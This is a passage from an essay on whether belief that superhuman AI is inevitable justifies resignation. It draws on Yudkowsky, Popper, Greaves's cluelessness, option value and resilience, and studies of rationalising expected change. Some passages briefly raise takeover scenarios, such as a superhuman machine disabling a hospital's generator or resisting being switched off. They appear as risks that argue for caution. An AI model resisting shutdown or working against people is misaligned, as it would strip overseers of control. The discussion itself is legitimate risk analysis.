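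Many readers hated the phrase. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But he finds the framing "demotivating and depressing", and doubts that it would help him maximise those odds. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand, and playing to your outs means playing so that you win if it comes. Other readers said they would fight harder for survival than for dignity. Some found the post a relief, because they no longer had to pretend that a plan would work.

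Ladish's objection is a good one by Yudkowsky's own standard. If the phrase makes people work less, it lowers the odds of survival and so is undignified. But people who follow Ladish's alternative and play to their outs can easily start inventing outs. A poker player with two outs and 46 unseen cards knows that the chance of drawing one is about 4 per cent, while nobody has a similar count of the ways AI might turn out well. Which phrase works better probably depends on whether a person is more prone to despair or to wishful thinking.

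### Yudkowsky since 2025

In 2022 Yudkowsky also thought that restraint by a few companies would achieve little. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He has since put much more of his effort into getting governments to stop everybody. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky helped to write, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it.

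Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will build it. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away 1,000 electronic copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and told readers that "we need all hands on deck" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

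In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky (2025) still describes the world as heading toward its end by default. When journalists ask how he copes, he usually says he greatly dislikes drama and remembers that the end of the world is not about him. As a fiction writer, he regards going mad in the face of the apocalypse as a cliché, and he doesn't think an intelligent character would make bad decisions just to show distress. He doubts his methods will work for many other people.

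Yudkowsky is therefore one of the most pessimistic people in this debate, but also one of the least resigned. Similarly, patients with a poor prognosis sometimes attend every appointment without expecting to recover.

### When giving up is reasonable

Giving up is sometimes the right decision. Effort is worthwhile when its expected benefit is greater than the sacrifice it requires. The expected benefit is how much the effort raises the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by how much better that outcome would be. People therefore have good reason to stop when they have no influence on the outcome, or when using their influence would require a sacrifice greater than the expected benefit.

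People lack influence less often than it seems, because a group can sometimes change an outcome that no member could change alone. Moravec's mosquitoes pushing at a boulder might move it if there were enough of them. Suppose a million people campaign for a treaty, and their campaign adds one percentage point to the chance that eight billion people survive. On average, it saves 80 million lives, or 80 per campaigner. The real figure for any one person could be far lower, since the millionth campaigner may add almost nothing, or far higher if that person runs an AI company.

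How much people give up by trying to influence the outcome also varies. A nurse with two small children and no contacts in politics or technology may reasonably decide that she can do more good by spending her evenings at home, without believing that anything is inevitable. Her reasons don't apply to the head of an AI laboratory. The effort may harm other people too, as it would in de Garis's war.

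Someone can also give up on one thing to do another. A cancer patient may refuse a third course of chemotherapy because it would give her only two more weeks and make the rest of her life miserable. She is resigned to dying, but she may be busy seeing friends and settling her affairs. Similarly, a researcher who concludes that nobody can prevent superhuman machines has more time to work on controlling them.

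The stakes are so high that even a small doubt about the outcome matters. A movement with a 5 per cent chance of raising humanity's probability of survival by one percentage point, and otherwise no effect, would still save 4 million lives on average. But people who based every decision on such calculations would never take a day off, and they would probably burn out as Yudkowsky did. Doing a bearable amount for a long time is usually better.

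A decision to give up also needs checking from time to time, because people's influence can change. In 2022 Yudkowsky treated it as a remote possibility that two leading AI companies would hold back. Four years later the heads of the biggest AI companies called for a slowdown, so the belief that no company would ever ask for one is no longer a reason to give up.

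## If the outcome cannot be predicted, does resignation follow?

People can also give up on influencing a singularity because they are uncertain about everything beyond it. Vinge wrote of an opaque wall across the future, and if nobody can see past the wall, it seems pointless to plan for the other side. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee anything about the world after a singularity.
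2. So nobody can expect one action to lead to a better world after a singularity than another action would.
3. Effort is worthwhile only when we can expect it to do some good.
4. So there is no point in trying to influence the world after a singularity.

Chrysippus answered the idle argument by pointing out that calling a doctor might be what leads to the patient's recovery. His answer is weaker if the patient has no idea whether doctors cure people or kill them.

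Even if the argument for resignation works, it applies only to what happens after a singularity. People would still have reason to care about the years before it, when they might lose their jobs or fight a war over the machines. They would also have reason to care about whether it is delayed, since they know roughly what another ten years of ordinary life would be like.

Hardly anyone fully accepts that the outcome cannot be predicted. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would follow the singularity, but he drew conclusions from them. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a repeating tape loop. Immortal minds would therefore have to grow, and he doubted they would feel much for the people they had once been.

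### A prediction about the far side

Some people get from the first premise to the second by assuming that nothing we do now will make any difference. This assumption, the independence claim, is itself a prediction about the world after a singularity. To know that a treaty, a safeguard and a more careful builder would all lead to the same result, we would have to know where each one leads, and we can't know that if the outcome is unpredictable.

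Someone who can't predict anything about the outcome can't predict that machines will supersede humanity either. Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about how the machines will behave. If he can foresee that much, other people may be able to foresee something too, including ways to make the machines less dangerous.

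The inevitability claim is easier to combine with the unpredictability claim, because it is only that the machines will arrive. A midwife can be sure that a baby will be born this week and have no idea what sort of adult it will become. Vinge could consistently believe that the singularity was coming and that nobody could see beyond it. But resignation doesn't follow from these beliefs. Parents don't know how their children will turn out, yet they rarely conclude that it doesn't matter how they raise them.

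### Popper and the prophets

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that unpredictability was a good reason to reject claims of historical inevitability. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that laws govern history and give it a necessary direction and end. He attributed this belief to Plato, Hegel and Marx, and thought it had helped tyrants. He worked on *The Poverty of Historicism* and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand during the Second World War, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that he called these books his "war effort".

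Popper's main argument is that we can't predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and we can't predict what we will know. If we could, we would know it already. Popper had developed most of the book's other arguments by 1935, but he thought they showed only that historicism was "a poor method", as *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts. He considered the later argument about knowledge a strictly logical refutation of historicism.

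If Popper was right that new knowledge can't be predicted, the claim that a singularity is inevitable is harder to defend, because a singularity depends on whatever discoveries people still need to make before they can build a superhuman machine. Believers in the event horizon say that forecasting will fail once cleverer minds have ideas that we can't have, but people already have ideas that nobody predicted, so forecasting should be unreliable before then too. Putting more weight on the unpredictability of new knowledge should therefore make someone less sure that the machines are coming.

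Popper's argument proves less than he hoped, though. An article in Mises Wire questions the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and the Human Genome Project is a good counterexample. When the project began in 1990, nobody knew the sequence of human DNA, but its planners predicted that they would have it within fifteen years, and they finished two years early. Somebody who doesn't know how to build a superhuman machine could likewise have good evidence that engineers will build one. Popper's argument is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to be certain of this, but not a reason to ignore the evidence.

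Popper thought his argument still allowed some predictions about society. Economists, for example, could predict that bread will become scarce if a government fixes its price below what it costs to bake. People deciding what to do need conditional predictions like this one. They need to know whether a disaster is more likely if the builders skip their safety tests, but not whether one will happen.

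Popper also denied that history has laws of development. He thought people who claimed to have found one had usually found a trend, which lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. For this reason, he would have objected to the name of Henry Adams's "Law of Acceleration". Coal extraction doubled at a regular rate while there were more seams to open and more buyers for the coal, and nothing guaranteed that there always would be.

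Popper did not recommend resignation. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, begins a chapter on him with his remark that "instead of posing as prophets we must become the makers of our fate". Popper wanted governments to make small reforms, look for their mistakes and correct them, because nobody knows enough to redesign a whole society at once. This is good advice as long as people survive their mistakes and can undo them. Switching on a machine that nobody can switch off is a very large reform, and Popper's method seems to count against doing so at all.

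### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Vinge discovered this limit on prediction as a young writer, when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI. According to the article, people can't predict exactly what a cleverer mind will do, but they can still know something about it.

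Its main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it would beat nearly everybody. As a chess program gets better, people become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

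You can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict any of its moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each possible move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You are as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as you are about Deep Blue's, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

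The right reaction to a surprising move also depends on which program made it. If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

As with Deep Blue, people might be unable to predict how a superhuman machine would pursue its goals but still expect it to achieve them. Those goals would therefore be extremely important, and the machine's builders may be able to influence them before switching it on. So people can have a very good reason to act now even if they can't predict the machine's methods.

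The comparison has limits because IBM's programmers chose Deep Blue's goal, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. Engineers who train an AI on human writing can't be nearly as sure what goal it will end up with. Arbital argues that people could still learn something about a mind whose goals they did not know. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. But we would learn little from that about whether the machine was friendly.

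A predictable outcome can also be bad. Anyone who plays Deep Blue for their life should be frightened because they can expect to lose, and a person who expects superhuman machines to oppose us has a similar reason for pessimism. This is a respectable argument for expecting machines to supersede us. But it depends on predicting something about life after the singularity, so nobody can consistently combine it with the claim that life after the singularity is unknowable.

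People can also prepare for a new kind of society without foreseeing its inventions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. They write that it would have been useful then to think about what an industrial world would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. A reformer in 1800 who expected more people to work in factories could have campaigned for safer ones without knowing what the factories would make in 1950.

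Forecasts from the experts surveyed by Amadori and colleagues range from a golden age to human extinction. But believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, and differ mainly over whether its operators will be able to control it. Nobody should be very confident when experts disagree this much, but their disagreement doesn't show that every forecast is worthless.

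### Two points in a hundred

Uncertainty about the outcome does not determine whether effort is wasted, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100, a bad one is worth 0, and preparing subtracts 1 from either. Without preparation, the chance of a good outcome is 50 per cent, so doing nothing is worth 50 on average.

| Chance of a good outcome if people prepare | Average value after the cost | Gain or loss from preparing |
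|---|---|---|
| 45% | 44 | −6 |
| 50% | 49 | −1 |
| 52% | 51 | +1 |
| 55% | 54 | +4 |

Suppose preparation is worth its cost only if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than one percentage point. People should then prepare if doing so raises the chance from 50 to 52 per cent, even though the outcome remains almost as hard to predict. They should do nothing if preparation leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

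Improving the odds of a good outcome can be worthwhile even though a singularity would happen only once. In a raffle with 100 tickets and a single prize of £100, someone who already holds 50 tickets should accept an offer of two more for £1. The two tickets are worth £2 on average, although the buyer will still have very little idea whether they are going to win.

The example is harder if nobody knows what preparation will do. Suppose it could lower the chance of a good outcome by as much as five percentage points or raise it by as much as five. Preparing might then be worth anything from −6 to +4. A person who thought every effect in that range equally likely would get an average value of −1 and could decide not to prepare. But if she has no good reason to treat the effects as equally likely, or to weight them in any other way, she can't determine from these numbers whether she should prepare.

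A more careful defender of resignation should say that our actions may make an enormous difference to what happens after a singularity, but that we can't tell which of them will make things better.

### The old lady and the dictator

Philosophers call this kind of ignorance cluelessness. James Lenman used it in 2000 to attack consequentialism, the theory that whether an action is right depends only on how good its consequences are. Lenman argued that consequentialism can't tell us what to do if we have no idea what most of the consequences will be. The problem extends beyond consequentialism, because almost everybody thinks consequences matter to some extent.

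In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves illustrates the problem with the example of somebody helping an old lady across the road. Both of them are slightly late for the rest of the day, and they slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that night, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly mean that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child will then be born and do different things. The combined effects of such changes, which could easily include a murderous dictator, will probably be much larger than the benefit of one safe crossing.

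The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an action die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the action is likely to grow with each generation. The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out either, because the more of them there are, the larger the difference between them is likely to be. If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by about 80 on average. With a million tosses, the numbers will still be roughly equal, but the average difference will be about 800.

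So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady will make the world better in the long run. Greaves thinks we should help her anyway. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. If we give both stories the same probability, they cancel out when we work out the average value of helping, and we are left with the foreseeable benefit of getting her across the road.

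Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no evidence favouring one over another. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If you know only that somebody is about to take a book of a single colour from a shelf, you could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of a half, or you could list ten colours and give red a tenth.

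Greaves concedes that the principle of indifference is false as a general rule, and that nobody knows exactly when it applies. But she thinks it clearly applies to a coin we know nothing about, and that researchers rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that without it we would have to give up practical rationality altogether.

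This kind of ignorance could be a strong argument for resignation about a singularity. If every story in which preparation helps is matched by an equally plausible one in which it does harm, the stories cancel out, and preparation is a waste unless it also does some good before the singularity. But this is hard to believe of everything that people might do. Suppose one company trains its machine to protect people and another trains its machine to torture them. The second machine could somehow lead to the happier future, but nobody would think that just as likely. Anyone who prefers the first company accepts that we have some idea of how present actions affect what happens after a singularity.

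### When the reasons conflict

Real choices are rarely so easy. Greaves uses the term "complex" cluelessness for the harder cases, where we have good reasons to think that one action will have better long-run results than another, good reasons to think the opposite, and no obvious way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. The children who survive will affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether a larger population is good or bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they don't cancel out as the stories about the old lady do.

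Warning people about a dangerous technology can also either reduce the danger or increase it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging faster American research. Germany never came close to building one, but the United States built atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan. Einstein later regretted signing the letter, though he thought the danger from Germany had partly justified it. Warning governments about superhuman machines today might persuade them to stop the machines from being built, or that they must have one first. Vinge had similar doubts about intelligence amplification.

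Philosophers disagree about how much of our ignorance is like this. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Burch-Brown is more optimistic in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014). She uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we can't follow the consequences of any single act, so we have good reason to adopt strategies based on those patterns.

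A casino relies on similar reasoning. It can't predict any single spin of a roulette wheel, but it can expect to make money over a year because a gambler who bets on red at a European table loses 19 times out of 37 on average, or about 51 per cent of the time. The comparison is weaker for a singularity, since nobody can look back on thousands of them to learn which kinds of preparation tend to work. But people have plenty of experience with other dangerous machines, and rules such as testing a machine before relying on it have a good record.

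### Permission to do nothing

Even if we are clueless in the complex way about whether preparation will help, it is not clear that we should give up. Greaves considers the possibility that a rational person in this position should keep in mind every set of probabilities that fits the evidence equally well, rather than settle on one. In the numerical example, preparing gains 4 under some of these sets and loses 6 under others.

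Greaves then compares three rules for deciding which actions are allowed. The table applies them to the example.

| Rule | Preparing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: an action is allowed unless some other action is better on every set of probabilities | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restrictive: an action is allowed only if no other action is better on any set | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Supervaluational: an action is definitely allowed or forbidden only if all the sets agree | Unsettled | Unsettled |

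None of these rules requires people to do nothing. The liberal rule is the most permissive toward resignation, but it equally permits a lifetime of campaigning for a treaty. Under the restrictive rule, giving up is as wrong as every other option. Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, because a person has to choose a particular action when there is no definite answer about which actions are permissible.

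Greaves also considers a sceptic who says that a rational person will settle on her own probabilities, however unclear the evidence. Two people with the same evidence might then reach opposite conclusions. If one thinks on balance that preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, she should prepare, but if the other thinks it has no effect, he should not spend money or effort on it. His resignation would be justified, but only by his estimate of what preparation would achieve, and she could try to change his mind by disputing that estimate.

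Cluelessness therefore gives people at most permission to do nothing, which may be a relief to someone exhausted by worrying about AI. But that permission can't justify telling humanity to accept its displacement, because nobody knows whether acceptance would do more good than harm, just as nobody knows this about resistance. Doing nothing is also a choice with consequences that stretch into the far future, and we are just as clueless about those.

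People don't usually treat this sort of ignorance as a reason to give up on ordinary life. Greaves points out that people choose careers, have children and decide whether to give up caffeine when there are good arguments on both sides and no accepted way to weigh them. She thinks someone paralysed by every such choice would seem almost ill. In a forum discussion of a related paper, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one commenter notes that similar arguments seem to apply to self-interest, but says he still won't wander blindly into the road.

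The old lady crossing the road is an easier case than the singularity, because being hit by a car has obvious and immediate effects. But many disasters people want to prevent before or during a singularity would also have obvious and immediate effects. If superhuman machines killed everybody, that would be terrible for the people who died, whatever happened over the next million years. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman's paper of the same title, argues that high stakes that we can't see don't undermine our ordinary judgements about which actions have better expected results. On that view, we should try to prevent the deaths for the same reason that we help the old lady.

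### What waiting is worth

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, if people can learn something in the meantime. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose that crossing into a singularity is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, staying put is worth 0, and crossing is irreversible.

Crossing now is worth 0 on average, the same as staying. Suppose people can first give up 5 for a test that shows for certain whether crossing would be good or bad. Half the time they learn it would be good, so they cross and get 100. The other half, they stay and get 0. That averages 50, or 45 after subtracting the 5 for the test. A test that taught them nothing would leave them 5 worse off.

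A real test would be somewhere in between. The next table shows the value of waiting if people cross when the test indicates that crossing is good and stay put when it indicates that crossing is bad.

| How often the test is right | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin) | −5 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 75% | 20 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 100% | 45 |

Nobody can test a singularity without having one. Researchers can only test weaker machines and study their parts, and the results may not tell them much about stronger ones. But even a test that is wrong 40 per cent of the time would be worth having, because the stakes are so high compared with what would be lost by waiting.

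Option value is greatest when people know least. If they were 99 per cent sure that crossing would be good, or 99 per cent sure that it would be bad, they would do better to act on that belief without testing it. With these payoffs, a decisive test is worthwhile whenever the chance of a good result is between 5 and 95 per cent. So a person who says that the far side is a complete mystery has a stronger case for waiting than someone who thinks they know what is there. De Garis's Terrans went further and concluded from the same mystery that people should never cross.

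Waiting helps only if people are able to delay and willing to stay put after a bad result. Their ability to delay depends on the rivalry between developers, because a rival who crosses first takes everybody along. If there is a 50 per cent chance of that happening before the result of the decisive test comes in, waiting for the test is worth 20 instead of 45. Once the chance reaches 90 per cent, waiting is worth nothing. If people would go ahead despite a bad result, the test only delays them.

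The loss from waiting may also be much larger than 5, for example if waiting postpones cures for common diseases. If the loss is 50, even a perfect test would be no better than crossing blindly. Anyone who recommends waiting should therefore be able to say what people will learn and roughly when. A delay in which nobody does research has no option value, though the extra years of ordinary life might still make it worthwhile.

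Some of this research has begun. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether AI can automate AI research. Such automation would be an early warning of very fast progress. In the first tests on open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. AI has improved much faster at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, so the researchers plan to repeat the tests as new models appear. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that reducing uncertainty should be a major aim of policy.

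### Preparing without a forecast

People can prepare for some disasters without knowing which one is coming. A hospital's emergency generator, for example, is useful whether a storm, a fire or a hacker cuts off the electricity. Such preparation builds resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it.

Resilience makes a bad outcome less bad, so it can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to prevent one. In the earlier example, a bad outcome was worth 0. Suppose that by giving up 1, people could make it worth 10 instead. If the chance of a bad outcome is 50 per cent, they gain 5 on average and give up 1. The measure is worthwhile as long as the chance of a bad outcome is more than 10 per cent. A person could therefore support it without knowing whether 20 or 80 per cent was the better forecast.

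Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI and say it "must become central". They want a broad set of defences, with good values in AI as only one of them, partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so people can't rely on every developer being careful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, propose a resilience agenda for critical infrastructure in the United States, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against its risks.

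Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that there is an opaque wall. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, which will limit how fast AI changes society. For instance, AI may discover new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. If they are right, the future will be uncertain in the usual way, and people will be able to correct many of their mistakes as they go. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and say that some of the industry's fiercest critics assume the same.

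Those critics can reply that resilience works much better against accidents than against an opponent. A hospital's emergency generator will help in a storm, but a superhuman machine trying to cut the hospital's power would probably disable the generator too. A society that could recover from cyberattacks, unemployment and an epidemic might still have no defence against a machine that could outwit everybody in it. If such a machine is possible, people need caution as well as resilience, which means putting off irreversible steps until there is some evidence that they are safe.

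Caution has its own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. So a cautious government should probably not restrict every use of AI. It could let hospitals read X-rays with a program that they could stop using next week, and refuse to let anyone switch on a machine that would resist being switched off. The government could make that distinction without knowing what the world will be like in 2100, as long as it knew which decisions it could reverse.

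## What does believing a change inevitable do to people?

People sometimes resign themselves to a change without being persuaded by an argument. They may view it more favorably because they expect it and have to live with it, or they may stop trying because they believe nothing will work. Psychologists and social scientists have studied both responses, though mostly to elections, traffic laws and climate change rather than AI.

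### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Psychologists use "sweet lemon" for the reverse effect, in which something unwelcome looks better once a person expects to get it. Both effects are hard to detect, because people also tend to expect what they already want. Before the American election of 1980, voters who liked a candidate were more likely to think he would win, but that doesn't show whether the preference or the expectation came first. To find out whether expectations change preferences, researchers have to change what people expect.

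*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes an experiment from the week before the 2000 presidential election. The researchers gave a short questionnaire to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. It began with one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. The forecasts ranged from a win for Al Gore by 51 per cent to 43, through a tie, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

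Republicans rated a Bush presidency more highly when the forecast favoured Bush, and a Gore presidency more highly when it favoured Gore. Democrats also rated a Gore presidency more highly when Gore was favoured. Their ratings of Bush rose slightly with his chances, but a trend at least that strong would appear about 7 times in 100 even if his chances had no effect on their ratings. Independent and undecided voters showed no clear trend for either man. This counts against the idea that people were simply following the crowd, because the undecided should then have changed their ratings most. Kay and colleagues think these voters did not care enough about the result to need to reconcile themselves to it.

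People can also learn what other voters think from an election forecast, and this election was exceptionally close. So the researchers ran a second study, with 203 Stanford students, that left public opinion out. Each student read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either large or small. Students viewed a large change more favourably when the stated chance was higher, whether it was an increase or a cut. For small changes, the likelihood made no difference.

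This is good evidence that people think better of an important change when they expect it, but only a little better. Students still greatly preferred cuts to increases, and party loyalty affected voters' ratings far more than the forecast did. If the same is true of AI, people who think superhuman machines are inevitable might mind them somewhat less. That is much milder than Sutton's pride in them or Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, and both men have their own reasons for those views.

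### Certain, or only very likely

Other psychologists had found the opposite effect, called reactance, in which people value a freedom more when somebody tries to take it away. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suspected that the response depends on whether the loss is certain.

Researchers first told 76 students that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the limits were certain liked them more, and those who thought them merely likely liked them less. Both effects came from frequent drivers, since students who seldom drove hardly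 reacted.

The first study had only about 25 students in each group, so the second matters more. In the second, 258 Americans read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, and some also read that a ban was certain, very likely or fairly likely. Half read about the United States and half about India. Those told that a ban at home was certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than did people who had read nothing about a ban. Those told that it was very likely or fairly likely said that it mattered more. News of a ban in India had no clear effect, which suggests that people were not simply inferring from the government's confidence that a ban must be sensible.

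If this carried over to AI, a forecaster who gave superhuman machines a 95 per cent chance might provoke resistance, while one who called them inevitable might produce acceptance. But the evidence is inconsistent about how people respond just short of certainty. Kay and colleagues found that students were already less hostile to a large fee increase when it was 80 per cent likely. Perhaps people respond differently to losing money and losing a freedom, but neither pair of studies tested this.

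Findings about a speed limit also may not apply to the end of human control, which is a much larger change. Laurin and colleagues warned that people might refuse to rationalise some restrictions even if they were certain to take effect, such as the American government announcing that it would arrange all marriages. People could well refuse to rationalise being superseded by machines too. Laurin and colleagues also suggested that citizens may tolerate a regime that seems permanent, then turn against it once they learn that similar regimes have fallen. If so, one successful ban on a dangerous AI system might reduce resignation more than arguments would.

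### After the change arrives

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) examined people's reactions to three real changes: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a limited smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. People expected all three changes but viewed them more favourably once they took effect. Laurin said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that when an expected event happens, we immediately start "twisting our perceptions" to feel better about it.

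Laurin could not randomly assign people to live under a ban, so other events at the time may have contributed to the change in attitudes. The size of the change also varies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while the Court's decision to legalise same-sex marriage had a smaller effect on attitudes.

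These findings suggest that polls taken before a powerful AI system arrives may overstate how much people will object afterwards, though this assumes that people survive its arrival. A company that expected people to get used to the system would have a reason to release it first and ask for approval later.

### Where a belief comes from

These studies are not grounds for dismissing people who welcome the machines. Moravec may have admired his mind children because he was sure that nobody could stop them, but that would not show that somebody could. The researchers supplied the forecast and measured how much people liked the predicted outcome. They did not test whether people call something inevitable because they find the thought comforting.

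The studies can't show that replacement would be bad, either. A man whose dentist says a tooth has to come out may rationalise the loss by deciding he never liked the tooth, but he may still be better off without it.

A comforting belief can still be true. Moravec's admiration for the machines may comfort him, but people who campaign against superhuman AI also have a motive to believe it can be stopped, since they would hate to think they had wasted years on a hopeless cause. The studies are more useful to someone examining their own opinions. A person who has begun to like the idea of machine successors, but has learned nothing new about them except that they are probably coming, should be suspicious of the change.

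### Thinking that nothing will work

Fatalism might also discourage people from acting. The best evidence comes from research on climate change. *Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) analysed two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were generally more willing to change their behaviour or pay to address it. Those who thought it unstoppable were less willing, and their willingness depended less on whether they saw it as dangerous.

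This fits the idea that fear leads to action mainly when people think action can work. But a survey can't show whether the fatalism or the unwillingness to pay came first. Somebody who doesn't want to pay more for petrol has a motive to decide that the planet is doomed. The fatalists may also have been reasoning well from a false belief, since it is rational not to pay for a remedy you think is useless.

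The result may not apply to AI. Almost everyone burns fuel and can burn a little less, but very few people train the most powerful AI models. Believing that superhuman machines are unstoppable would therefore discourage most people from changing few, if any, of their own habits.

### What people think about AI

Researchers do not seem to have asked a representative sample of people whether anyone can prevent superhuman AI. Nor do they seem to have published an experiment in which they told some people that it was inevitable and others that it was not, then compared their support for regulation or their plans for their own lives. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, studied 159 people's feelings about a singularity, which is a different question.

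The closest poll is probably Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. According to its headline, readers think it is too late to stop AI, but 46 per cent of the more than 1,700 respondents said that development must stop now. Readers chose whether to take part, so the figures can't be taken to represent the public. Still, the contrast suggests that people may want something stopped while doubting that anyone will stop it.

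Better surveys have asked related questions. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* found that more than half of Americans feel they have not much say, or none, in whether AI plays a part in their lives. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Neither answer amounts to fatalism about AI, because people can lack control over AI without believing that its course is fixed, and someone who distrusts this government may trust the next one.

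Many Americans still want something done about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59 per cent favour strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25 per cent favour minimal regulation. The share who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them, though some opponents may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

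Fear of AI doesn't seem to turn people against regulation either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who thought AI was a high risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent, yet 96 per cent of them wanted reducing the risk to be a priority. The estimate was for *unimpeded* development, so someone could give a high number and still believe that people could prevent the disaster. People who attend such an event are also probably more interested in the subject than most.

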